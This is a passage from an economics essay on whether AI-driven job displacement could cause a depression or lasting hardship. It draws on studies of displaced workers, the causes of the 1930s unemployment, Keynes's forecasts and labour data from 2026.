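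The slow-adoption argument need not assume that AI is weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may well find promising drugs faster, for example, but each drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. Two of the three made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

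Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the gap persists, AI will struggle to take over whole jobs that mix both kinds of task, even when it does very well on tests.

Drug trials are a favourable example for this view because the law requires them. A company can usually replace its customer-service staff with AI without anyone's permission. Some layoffs could therefore come early, while larger benefits such as new medicines wait for approval. Kapoor and colleagues do not promise a painless transition, and they plan to study how AI disrupts labour markets. They argue that institutions need serious reform, which slow adoption would allow time for.

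### The price of computing

AI needs chips, data centres and electricity. Citadel Securities argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing than the economy now uses. Rising demand for computing would push up its price, and firms would stop automating a task once AI cost more than a worker.

A limit on computing would protect low-paid workers much better than high-paid ones. Suppose one task pays $60 an hour and another pays $20, and the computing needed to automate either costs $10 an hour. If that cost rises to $30, firms have no reason to automate the $20 task but still save $30 an hour by automating the $60 one. Firms would therefore tend to use scarce computing to replace the highest-paid work. Because high earners account for a large share of consumer spending, the limit could save many jobs and still allow a sizeable fall in demand.

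It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about investment. Building data centres supports spending now, but it adds to the supply of computing, which makes AI cheaper later. The construction boom and the high prices might coexist for a few years, but they could not be relied on to do so indefinitely.

### New work since 1940

The best evidence that displaced workers will find other work comes from census records. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) studied the index that US census staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When staff keep seeing a job title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions, excluded titles that had only been reworded, and estimate that roughly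 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work.

These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau does not count how many workers hold each title. If 40 per cent of an occupation's titles were new, the study assumed that 40 per cent of its workers held them. Many new titles also describe a speciality within an older trade, such as "Solar photovoltaic electrician", or an old job that had become more common, such as "Sommelier", which entered the list only in 2010.

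Even at face value, 60 per cent over 78 years is less than one percentage point a year. The economy could absorb displaced workers faster than that, because older occupations can expand too. But this change in American jobs took most of a lifetime, so it offers little guidance on what would happen if AI displaced a tenth of the workforce in three years.

Autor and colleagues then asked which inventions create work. They compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of what each occupation produces and the tasks its workers perform. A patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of nail technicians, so it counted as augmentation because it could make their services more valuable. A patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers, so it counted as automation. Augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment, while automation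 reduced employment and did not lead to new titles in the occupations it affected. To check whether the inventions were causing these changes, they traced the inventions back to breakthroughs two decades earlier and found the same pattern.

The damage that automation does to demand for labour appears to have grown in the four decades after 1980, while the boost from augmentation has not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion. Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, people without a college education have found new work mostly in low-paid personal and health services. Those jobs keep people employed but do not replace the income they used to spend.

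In the same study, occupations that lost sales to Chinese imports gained new job titles more slowly, even after allowing for the fall in their employment. If weak demand has the same effect with AI, a slump would slow the arrival of new work just when displaced workers needed it most. The premises of the optimistic case are therefore less independent than they look, because a fall in demand would also weaken the labour market's main means of recovery.

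### Keynes's forecast

Both sides of the debate can find support in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. As the Depression began, Keynes warned of technological unemployment but called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and suggested that people might then work fifteen hours a week.

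Keynes forecast economic growth well but working hours poorly. Crafts (2021) finds in *The 15-Hour Week* that British output per person in 2011 was already just over five times its 1931 level. Men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, while the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted would mean 780. Citadel Securities concludes that Keynes underestimated how much people would want to buy. As goods became cheaper, people bought more and better ones and kept working to pay for them, which supports the claim that demand grows along with productivity.

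People did take some of the gain as free time, but mostly at the end of their lives. A 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Crafts calculates that his expected lifetime hours for leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 per cent. Saving for a longer retirement gave people a reason to keep working long weeks.

Keynes did not say how long the "temporary phase" would last. He blamed the unemployment of 1930 partly on rapid technical change and partly on a monetary system that kept interest rates too high, and the second explanation has held up better. The worst of the Depression came after he published the essay. Living standards still rose over the century as he had forecast, so a long record of rising living standards does not rule out a depression along the way.

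## The case for long hardship without a collapse

Keynes's "temporary phase" of unemployment could last for much of a person's working life. The third view is that AI makes a country richer without causing a depression, but particular workers and towns fall behind for decades. *The Technology Trap* (2019), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, made the historical case for this view before today's AI systems existed. Frey separates enabling technologies, which make workers more productive and create new jobs, from replacing technologies, which take over their work. According to City Journal's review of the book, Frey finds that the replacing technologies of recent decades resemble those of early industrial Britain. The enabling technologies of the twentieth century did much more for ordinary workers.

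Frey is hopeful about the long run, but only if governments manage the short run well. "People who lose out to automation will quite rationally oppose it," Frey writes, in a passage Gaskell quotes.

### When growth reaches workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) that higher productivity does not always end up raising wages. They call the belief that it does the "productivity bandwagon". They restate their argument in a shorter paper, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

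The belief confuses average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, with marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. Employers consider marginal productivity when deciding whether to hire or offer better pay. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 shirts a day, and an eleventh would add about ten more. New machines then let four people make 120 shirts a day. Average output per worker has tripled, from 10 to 30, but four people are enough to run the machines, so a fifth would add almost nothing and the owner has no reason to hire one.

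Automation can still help workers if it creates enough work elsewhere. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. Cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that many former spinners joined them. Then power looms automated weaving, and the weavers had few other options. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and retracted the claim in print two years later.

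Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks are a more dependable remedy because they raise the value of an additional worker. Even then, workers may gain little unless they have some power over how employers and governments divide the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together.

It is hard to tell from British history which condition matters more, because new tasks became common in the same half-century that workers gained votes and union rights. Other forces also affect who gains from growth. The National Interest's review of *The Technology Trap* objects that automation is not the only cause of inequality.

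### What a lost job costs

Records of individual workers provide stronger evidence of lasting harm. Economists compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who kept theirs, because pay would normally have changed anyway. The classic study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993. It used quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for a 5 per cent sample of Pennsylvania's employees, and focused on people who left a firm in the 1980s after at least six years there.

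Firms may lay off their weakest staff first, so low pay afterwards could reflect the worker rather than the layoff. Jacobson and colleagues therefore looked separately at workers who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 per cent, where good performers lost their jobs too. Their pay began to slip about three years before they left. Six years afterwards, the gap between their actual and expected pay was still 25 per cent of their old earnings, with little recovery after the third year. People who left healthier firms lost about half as much and caught up within three to five years.

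The sample excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so the 25 per cent loss mostly reflects lower pay among people who had found work again.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to see how much the timing of a layoff matters. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and added up their lost earnings over twenty years. They discounted later losses by 5 per cent a year, so a dollar lost after ten years counts as about 61 cents. Losing his job in a mass layoff cost a man the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old pay if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

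Pennsylvania was an unusually bad case, with double-digit unemployment in the west of the state. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found smaller losses in Connecticut.

| Study | Workers in mass layoffs | Loss soon after | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Pennsylvania, 1980s | More than 50% | 25% after six years |
| Couch and Placzek | Connecticut | More than 30% | Up to 15% after six years |
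| Davis and von Wachter | American men, in expansions | 25% | About 10% after 10–20 years |
| Davis and von Wachter | American men, in recessions | 39% | 15–20% after 10–20 years |

When researchers expand Davis and von Wachter's comparison group to include people who left their firms for other reasons, the estimated losses shrink by about a quarter but remain large.

Some of the harm is to people's health. Davis and von Wachter cite a study of men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, whose death rates at first rose by as much as 100 per cent. If the smaller increase that remained twenty years later lasted for life, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case, but studies in Sweden and Norway, which have generous welfare systems, also found more deaths in the years after a job loss. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026)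 describes the damage to mental health as substantial and long-lasting.

### Why pay does not recover

Someone who has spent years at a firm knows its machines, customers and colleagues, and much of that knowledge is worth little to another employer. In Pennsylvania, factory workers who found new jobs in exactly the same industry still earned 20 per cent less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less.

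Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury's *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (2020) studied people who lost their jobs in Washington state during the Great Recession. About 70 per cent moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as their old ones, yet their own hourly wages fell substantially. The loss of a good match between worker and employer explained more than half of the fall in wages.

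Technology can also change an occupation while a person is doing it. A bookkeeper who loses a job after fifteen years may find that new bookkeeping jobs require software that the old one did not. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured such changes using the skills listed in online job advertisements. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, as people without the new skills move to lower-paid occupations where their old skills are still useful. This explanation overlaps with the loss of a good match, so the two percentages cannot be added together.

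Even technology that helps an occupation can hurt people already in it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared patents with job tasks, much as Autor and colleagues did, but also followed individual workers' earnings. Technologies that augmented labour raised employment and total pay in the occupations they affected, but older and highly paid workers already there tended to have lower earnings growth, so a rise in employment can consist largely of jobs for newcomers.

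Large layoffs make all of this worse because many people with similar skills look for work in the same place at once. In Pennsylvania, long-term earnings losses were about $700 a quarter larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, than around Philadelphia. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that even if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia, the average loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller.

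More recently, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels examined four decades of American data on people whose jobs technology eliminated and found that recovery can take most of a decade, as Fortune (2026) reported. They think recent graduates may cope best with losing a job to AI, although many people expect graduates to suffer most.

### Why the averages can look healthy

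Suppose 2 per cent of workers lose a quarter of their pay this year. If everyone earned the same to begin with, total wages fall by 0.5 per cent, but average pay still goes up if everybody else gets a 1 per cent rise. The same thing could happen every year for a decade, leaving nearly a fifth of the workforce worse off, without producing a recession.

The unemployment rate can look healthy too, since it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In January 2026 the American rate was 4.3 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In the same month the Bureau surveyed people who had lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. Its *Worker Displacement* (2026) puts their number at 3.3 million, up by 746,000 from the previous survey. About 18 per cent were unemployed and another 16 per cent had left the labour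 force. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, compared with 62 per cent two years earlier. These figures cover layoffs of every kind, so they do not measure the effect of AI.

This is also why, on the third view, Engels' pause and the China shock look like closer precedents than 1929. During Engels' pause, British output per worker rose much faster than real wages for decades. The China shock eliminated jobs in American factory towns while the national economy grew. In the 1930s, a recovery in spending could restart idle factories. If AI eliminates an occupation while output grows, more spending will create other jobs but will not bring the old ones back.

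The contrast with 1929 is less sharp than it sounds, because losing a job costs workers far more in a recession. Davis and von Wachter's figures suggest that keeping unemployment low could roughly halve that cost, though it would not restore a lost occupation.

### Replies from the other two views

People who fear a depression can use the same evidence. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the Pennsylvania study, but it supports the direction of their argument more than the size of the effect. In their model's worked example, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, and each automated task cuts sales by 35 per cent of a wage. If workers recovered 75 per cent, as the Pennsylvania workers roughly did, the cut would be 12.5 per cent of a wage.

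But recovery depends on how many people lose their jobs at the same time. If 20 per cent of workers lost a quarter of their pay at once, total wages would fall by 5 per cent, and the resulting unemployment would increase each person's loss. Long hardship could then turn into a depression. The third view therefore holds only if displacement is slow enough for the rest of the economy to keep growing.

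Optimists can reply that average losses exaggerate what happens to most people. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied every West German plant closure from 2000 to 2005 that met their criteria. They compared each displaced worker with up to 20 people of the same sex, education, broad industry and occupation who had similar past earnings. A minority with catastrophic losses pulled up the average. The most common loss over five years was just three months' pay, and nearly a quarter of displaced workers earned more than their comparison group.

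The people who did well, whom Hanushek and colleagues call "adjusters", changed occupation, industry or region straight away. The "casualties" eventually made about as many moves, but later and without settling. Age, education and other recorded characteristics explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in losses, so a government could not easily have identified the casualties in advance. These findings are good evidence that displacement need not ruin most of those it affects, but they are less reassuring about AI, because moving quickly works only if other occupations and regions are hiring.

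*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives optimists a second reply, which is that job losses show up before new jobs do. Much of the new work comes from firms that do not exist when the layoffs begin. American firms founded between 1978 and 1993 kept, as a group, about 80 per cent of their initial jobs through their first five years, so each year's new firms added to total employment. Early figures may therefore make the outlook for employment seem worse than it is. But the new firms may well hire people other than the 50-year-olds who were laid off.

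### Where the three views part

All three views accept that AI will displace some people. They differ on four questions:

- **Did machines cause the slump of the 1930s?** If they did, AI might do the same even with sound banks. If money, banks and debt were to blame, job losses would have to set off a similar failure or cut spending very sharply.
- **How fast does AI displace work?** A depression requires losses to arrive faster than new work and government support can make up for them. Slower losses could still cause long hardship.
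- **How did past societies recover?** Optimists emphasise new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Johnson add votes and bargaining power, which can take decades to win.
- **Would institutions hold?** Mass job loss would test lenders, unemployment insurance, public finances and democratic politics together. The case for long hardship without a collapse assumes that they would survive, even if they did too little for the people who lost their jobs.

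## Did machines cause the unemployment of the 1930s?

Many Americans in the 1930s blamed machines for the Depression, and a few economists still think labour-saving technology played a central part. Most of the evidence suggests its role was smaller. Machines displaced some workers, who then could not find better jobs because of the slump.

### What people thought at the time

The worry that machines were causing unemployment began before the 1929 crash. In February 1928 the New York Times ran an article headed "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", with graphs showing that factories needed fewer workers for each unit of output. Alexopoulos and Cohen (2009), in *The Media is the Measure*, counted the newspaper's articles containing the phrase "technological unemployment" and found 13 in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s.

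In a January 1933 speech quoted in Pessimists Archive's *Einstein Blamed Automation for the Great Depression*, Albert Einstein said that better machines and organisation had reduced the need for labour and so "caused a progressive decrease in the purchasing power of the consumer". This is close to the spending loop that people now fear from AI. He pointed out that Germany and the United States were both in depression, although only Germany had crushing war debts. Both were mechanising, so he blamed machines. But both had also entered the slump on the gold standard, so the comparison could not show that machines were the cause.

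President Franklin Roosevelt partly agreed. In 1935 he told reporters that a return to 1929 output would put only about 80 per cent of the unemployed back to work, because industry had become much more efficient. That year Harry Hopkins, who ran the main federal work-relief agency, set up the National Research Project to study how new methods affected jobs. Roosevelt's estimate was reasonable, but it did not prove that work was running out, because higher spending could still have created jobs for the rest.

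The American Federation of Labor wanted to share out the available work through a thirty-hour week. The Senate passed a thirty-hour bill in April 1933, but it never became law. Business leaders generally replied that machines created more jobs than they destroyed, and pointed to new industries such as car-making. Even so, 36 of the 280 codes that industries had agreed to under Roosevelt's recovery programme by July 1934 restricted new machinery or extra capacity. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes in 1935.

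Other observers thought there was too little invention. In 1938, the economist Alvin Hansen feared that economic growth was over because technological innovation and population growth had run out, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* by Mokyr and colleagues.

Fear of machines may itself have done some harm, because people who expect to lose their jobs tend to spend less. The economist Robert Shiller warned in June 2026 that fears about AI could become self-fulfilling (Cirrone, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, 2026). A count of newspaper articles cannot measure how much such fears reduced spending in the 1930s.

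### Stiglitz's farm theory

The strongest modern case for blaming technology is about farms. *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Greenwald, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2012) argues that the Depression grew out of farms' success in producing more food. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so when farms produce more, prices fall by a larger percentage than sales rise, and farmers as a group earn less.

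Normally some of them would leave for the cities. In the paper's simplest model, a farmer produces a units of food and a city worker produces m units of manufactured goods. If p is the price of food in terms of manufactured goods, the farmer earns pa and the city worker earns m. Moving to the city costs a share f of a city wage, so farmers leave until

pa = (1 − f)m.

Suppose farm productivity a rises by 25 per cent. Once enough people have left farming, the food price p is 20 per cent lower than before the rise, but the remaining farmers earn as much as they did and everyone can buy cheaper food. Everybody gains if people can move freely, so the theory depends on something stopping them from moving.

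Delli Gatti and colleagues think that farmers could not afford to leave their farms. Most of their wealth was in land, buildings and equipment, which lost value along with their crops. Gross farm income fell from $13.9 billion in 1929 to $6.4 billion in 1932. The cities also soon had few jobs to offer. The farm share of the population fell from 29.9 to 24.8 per cent between 1920 and 1929, but was still 23.4 per cent in 1940.

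Cheap food also left city families with more to spend on other things, but Delli Gatti and colleagues argue that this did not offset the farmers' losses, because farmers had to cut back at once while city families could take their time spending what they saved. Farmers were poorer, so they spent more of each dollar, and few could borrow. Of the 5,096 American banks that failed from 1930 to 1932, 3,448 were in places with fewer than 2,500 people.

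For illustration, imagine a country with 25 farmers and 75 city workers. The farmers sell 100 units of food to the cities at $10 each, and the city workers earn $60 each. Farm output then rises by 20 per cent, and the price has to fall to $6 before people will buy all of it. Farm income drops from $1,000 to $720. If the farmers cannot move:

- Farmers have $280 less, and cut their purchases from the cities by 90 per cent of that, or $252.
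- City families save $280 on food, and spend 60 per cent of it, or $168, on city goods.
- City businesses lose $84 in sales overall.

If city workers then cut their spending by 60 cents for every dollar of pay they lose, sales eventually fall by $210, the pay of 3.5 workers. Nearly 5 per cent of city workers therefore lose their jobs because farms became more productive. If city families had spent enough of the money they saved on cheaper food to match the farmers' cuts in spending, the cities would have lost no jobs.

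On this theory, the Second World War ended the Depression both by creating demand and by moving people from farms into the army and arms factories. Delli Gatti and colleagues point out that the slump did not return when war spending stopped. But Americans also came out of the war with large savings, so this does not prove that moving people off farms was essential.

### The same theory applied to AI

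Stiglitz now uses the farm story as a warning about AI. In an interview for Gioino's *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives* (2026), he said the United States no longer needed so many farmers but "had no ability to move people out of the rural sector" until the war. He expects AI to affect routine office jobs especially, and says the country lacks the retraining programmes and other policies to manage the displacement. He also thinks the boom in AI investment is a bubble. If it burst while AI was displacing workers, they would be looking for jobs in a recession. In the longer run, he expects AI to help people such as teachers and plumbers more than it replaces them.

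The parallel with farming is imperfect. The farmers who lost income were poorer than the city families who gained from cheap food, which is why total spending could fall. Many of the office workers exposed to AI are well paid and have savings, so they could cut back more slowly. But much of the gain from AI may go to shareholders, who spend even less of each extra dollar. Office workers don't have to sell a farm before changing jobs, but they may need years of retraining.

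In July 2026, hundreds of economists and others signed a statement saying that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" and that leaders must build institutions to steer AI, according to the Associated Press article *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The Decoder reported that Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke both signed it. Bernanke's own research attributes the Depression to the gold standard, bank failures and debt, so someone can take the danger from AI seriously without blaming machines for the unemployment of the 1930s.

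### Where displaced farm workers went

If the farm theory is right, migration records should show machines pushing people off the land and the slump keeping them from moving to the cities. *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* (Boone and Wilse-Samson, 2023) looked for this pattern. By 1930 American farms had nearly a million tractors, the vast majority bought in the previous ten years.

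Boone and Wilse-Samson used the slope of the land to study the effects of mechanisation. Tractors work best on flat ground, and a local boom or slump does not change the slope. Simply comparing counties with many and few tractors could mislead, because heavily mechanised counties might also be richer or closer to big cities. The researchers combined county figures with census records for 9.3 million men traced from 1930 to 1940.

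The slump reversed the usual movement from farms to cities. The farm population fell from 32 million in 1920 to 30.5 million in 1927, but grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933. Newcomers went mainly to hilly areas with little machinery, where many appear to have joined relatives and grown their own food. Where the average slope was 10 percentage points steeper, the farm population grew by about 5 per cent more from 1930 to 1935. People on flatter, more mechanised land were more likely to leave their county but no more likely to leave farming, and many moved to poorer farms. Tenants left more often than owners, probably because they had no right to stay on the land.

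These results support part of the farm theory. Mechanised farms shed workers, and the slump kept those workers out of better jobs. But steeper counties did not gain people in this way during the 1920s, when tractors were spreading quickly, and the effect on farm population disappeared after 1935. The slump seems to have changed what happened to displaced workers, but there is less evidence here that they caused it.

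Some of the influence ran from the cities to the farms. Townspeople were more likely to move to a farm if their county depended on durable goods manufacturing, an industry the slump hit especially hard. But comparing counties cannot rule out the farm theory altogether, because it would miss a fall in spending that affected every county equally.

### Cheap electricity and concrete

*The Labor Market Consequences of Electricity Adoption* (Morin, 2015) provides clearer evidence that machines replaced workers, though only in one industry. Hydroelectric stations already turned 90 per cent of the energy in falling water into electricity, so they had little room to improve. Coal stations used only 25 per cent of the energy in coal and were becoming more efficient. Electricity prices therefore fell faster in states that relied on coal, for reasons that had little to do with local business conditions.

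Morin studied concrete because it is too heavy to transport far, so producers had to stay near their customers rather than move to where power was cheap. He compared census returns from 630 plants that operated in both 1929 and 1935.

Where electricity prices fell faster, plants used more electric machinery. Morin estimates that the change raised output per worker by 36 per cent and cut employment by 21 per cent. The plants charged less for concrete but did not sell significantly more of it. The working paper attributes up to about 80 per cent of the industry's job losses to cheaper electricity, but *The labour market consequences of technology adoption* (Morin, 2016) puts the share at only 15 per cent. Because these estimates differ so widely, it is much clearer that cheaper electricity reduced employment than by how much.

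The job losses were larger in counties where the Depression was deeper, plausibly because builders with few projects would not buy much more concrete even if it became cheaper. In a boom, plants might have used the same machines to produce more with the same staff. Morin also acknowledges that customers who save money on concrete can spend it elsewhere, creating jobs that don't appear in data on concrete plants.

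### Technology and jobs across the economy

Alexopoulos and Cohen tried to include those other jobs. They used the Library of Congress catalogue to count the new books on technology that American publishers released each year from 1909 to 1949. Publishers tend to release such books when an invention goes on sale, so the count shows roughly when new technology reached the market. They then checked what happened to employment after years with unexpectedly many titles.

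New technology lowered unemployment, and car and electrical technology had the clearest benefits. New mechanical technology had no clear effect on total employment, possibly because work on building and repairing machines made up for the jobs the machines replaced. Allowing for unusual conditions in the New Deal years of 1934 to 1939 hardly changed the results. The published version, Alexopoulos and Cohen's *The Medium Is the Measure* (2016), adds that new technology raised job vacancies and reduced business failures.

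Forty-one years of data is a small sample, and an average over the whole period could hide a few bad years. Counts of new books also track new inventions better than the spread of existing ones, such as the tractor. But the timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that invention caused the slump. The number of new titles on electrical engineering fell sharply between 1929 and 1932, while unemployment was soaring, and then recovered.

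Productivity also fell in the early years of the Depression, but it was recovering by 1934 and growing fast by the end of the decade. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, as Morin notes. Field based this on total factor productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from its labour and capital together. As progress sped up, unemployment fell from about 25 per cent in 1933 to 10 per cent in 1941. If rapid progress had been the main cause of unemployment, the rate should have risen instead.

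### Machines or money?

The monetary explanation fits the collapse in farm prices better than the farm theory does. Better machinery lowers food prices mainly by bringing more food to market, but total farm output was only slightly higher in 1932 than in 1929. Over the same period, the prices farmers received fell by 56 per cent. Delli Gatti and colleagues suggest that farmers had been storing crops before 1929 and then had to sell them, which may explain some of the fall. But the prices farmers paid for other goods also fell, by 32 per cent, so much of the drop in farm prices was part of a general deflation.

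The farm losses also look too small to explain the whole slump. If American city families had gained everything that farmers lost from 1929 to 1932, about $7.5 billion, and both groups had changed their spending as in the example above, city businesses would have lost about $5.6 billion in sales. American GDP at current prices fell by about $45 billion, with most of the decline outside farming. Lost exports, unpaid debts and rural bank failures would add to the damage from the farms, but debts and bank failures are also the main causes in the financial explanation.

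Delli Gatti and colleagues reply that the worst banking crises came late and that Canada suffered as much as countries whose banks failed. This is a good objection to an explanation based on banks alone, but it is weaker against one that includes debt deflation, which hurt Canada too.

The recovery is even harder to explain with the farm theory. Farm prices rose after the United States left the gold standard in 1933, and Boone and Wilse-Samson cite research that attributes much of that year's recovery to the rise. Meanwhile, farms continued to mechanise, and the share with tractors rose from 16.8 per cent in 1930 to 32.4 per cent in 1940. The American recovery of 1933 suggests that monetary policy helped a great deal, although Stiglitz argues in *Structural Transformation, Deep Downturns, and Government Policy* (2017) that it does little to end slumps of this kind.

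The timing of recovery in different countries also suggests that machines were not the main cause of the unemployment. Countries that left the gold standard early generally recovered sooner, and there is no obvious reason why leaving it would have stopped machines from replacing workers.

### What machines did contribute

Technology does help explain why unemployment lasted so long. By 1937 real GDP was almost exactly back to its 1929 level, but millions of people were still out of work. Output per worker had risen and the labour force had grown, so the country needed to produce more than in 1929 to employ everyone, much as Roosevelt had said. Unemployment almost disappeared once the war raised spending enough, even though machines had continued to improve.

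The farm and concrete studies also suggest that even a recession that AI did not cause could lead employers to replace staff with AI faster, just when few other employers were hiring.

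## How many jobs has AI displaced, and how fast could it go?

Nobody can count the jobs that AI has displaced, because employers who decide not to replace someone rarely record why. Economists estimate the effect by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure. By December 2026, they had found no mass job loss in the United States. Several had found that young people were struggling to enter occupations with high exposure, but they disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

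### Why low unemployment does not settle the question

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 6.9 million people were unemployed. The rate was 2.4 per cent among graduates aged 25 and over, who hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent from July to September, helped by the boom in AI investment, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

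Unemployment fell partly because the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million over the year while the adult population grew. The number of unemployed people dropped by 913,000, but the number with jobs also dropped, by 123,000. If the same share of adults had stayed in the labour force and the extra people had found no work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1 per cent, which is still fairly low. The share of adults in the labour force has barely changed since January, so there is no sign that people are steadily leaving it because of AI.

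The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of how hard it is to get hired. In October employers hired at a rate of 3.4 per cent of employment and laid people off at a rate of 1 per cent, near a historic low, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Slow hiring hurts people who need a job even when layoffs are rare. Firms can shrink an occupation without laying anyone off by not replacing people who leave.

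Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes two economists who disagreed about the figures. One called them "awesomely strong", because most people who want work already have it, and the other called them "shockingly weak". Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 per cent. A serious shortage of workers would normally push pay up faster, which supports the second view.

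Office jobs account for much of the weakness. A November study by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to slow hiring rather than layoffs, but notes that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. More recently, job openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Not every opening leads to a hire, but the increases suggest that employers in these industries still need workers.

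### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks and divided them into five groups.

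They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022), compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Workers over 30 in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

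Most of this came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

A 19 per cent gap is serious for the people affected but small for the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. The same share of national employment would be about 2 million jobs, but that is probably an overestimate, because exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of national employment.

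Some details point to AI as a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to it from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

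But they call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and give good reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs cuts this to 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and home working as well cuts it to 8, which is too imprecise to rule out chance.
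- **Earlier trends.** Exposed and less exposed occupations were already moving apart during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, although the difference had mostly closed by November 2022.
- **The sample.** The gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The sample has few very small firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

The education result is hard to interpret. Perhaps young graduates are struggling for some reason other than AI. Or perhaps AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against the first explanation.

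### Why other studies find less

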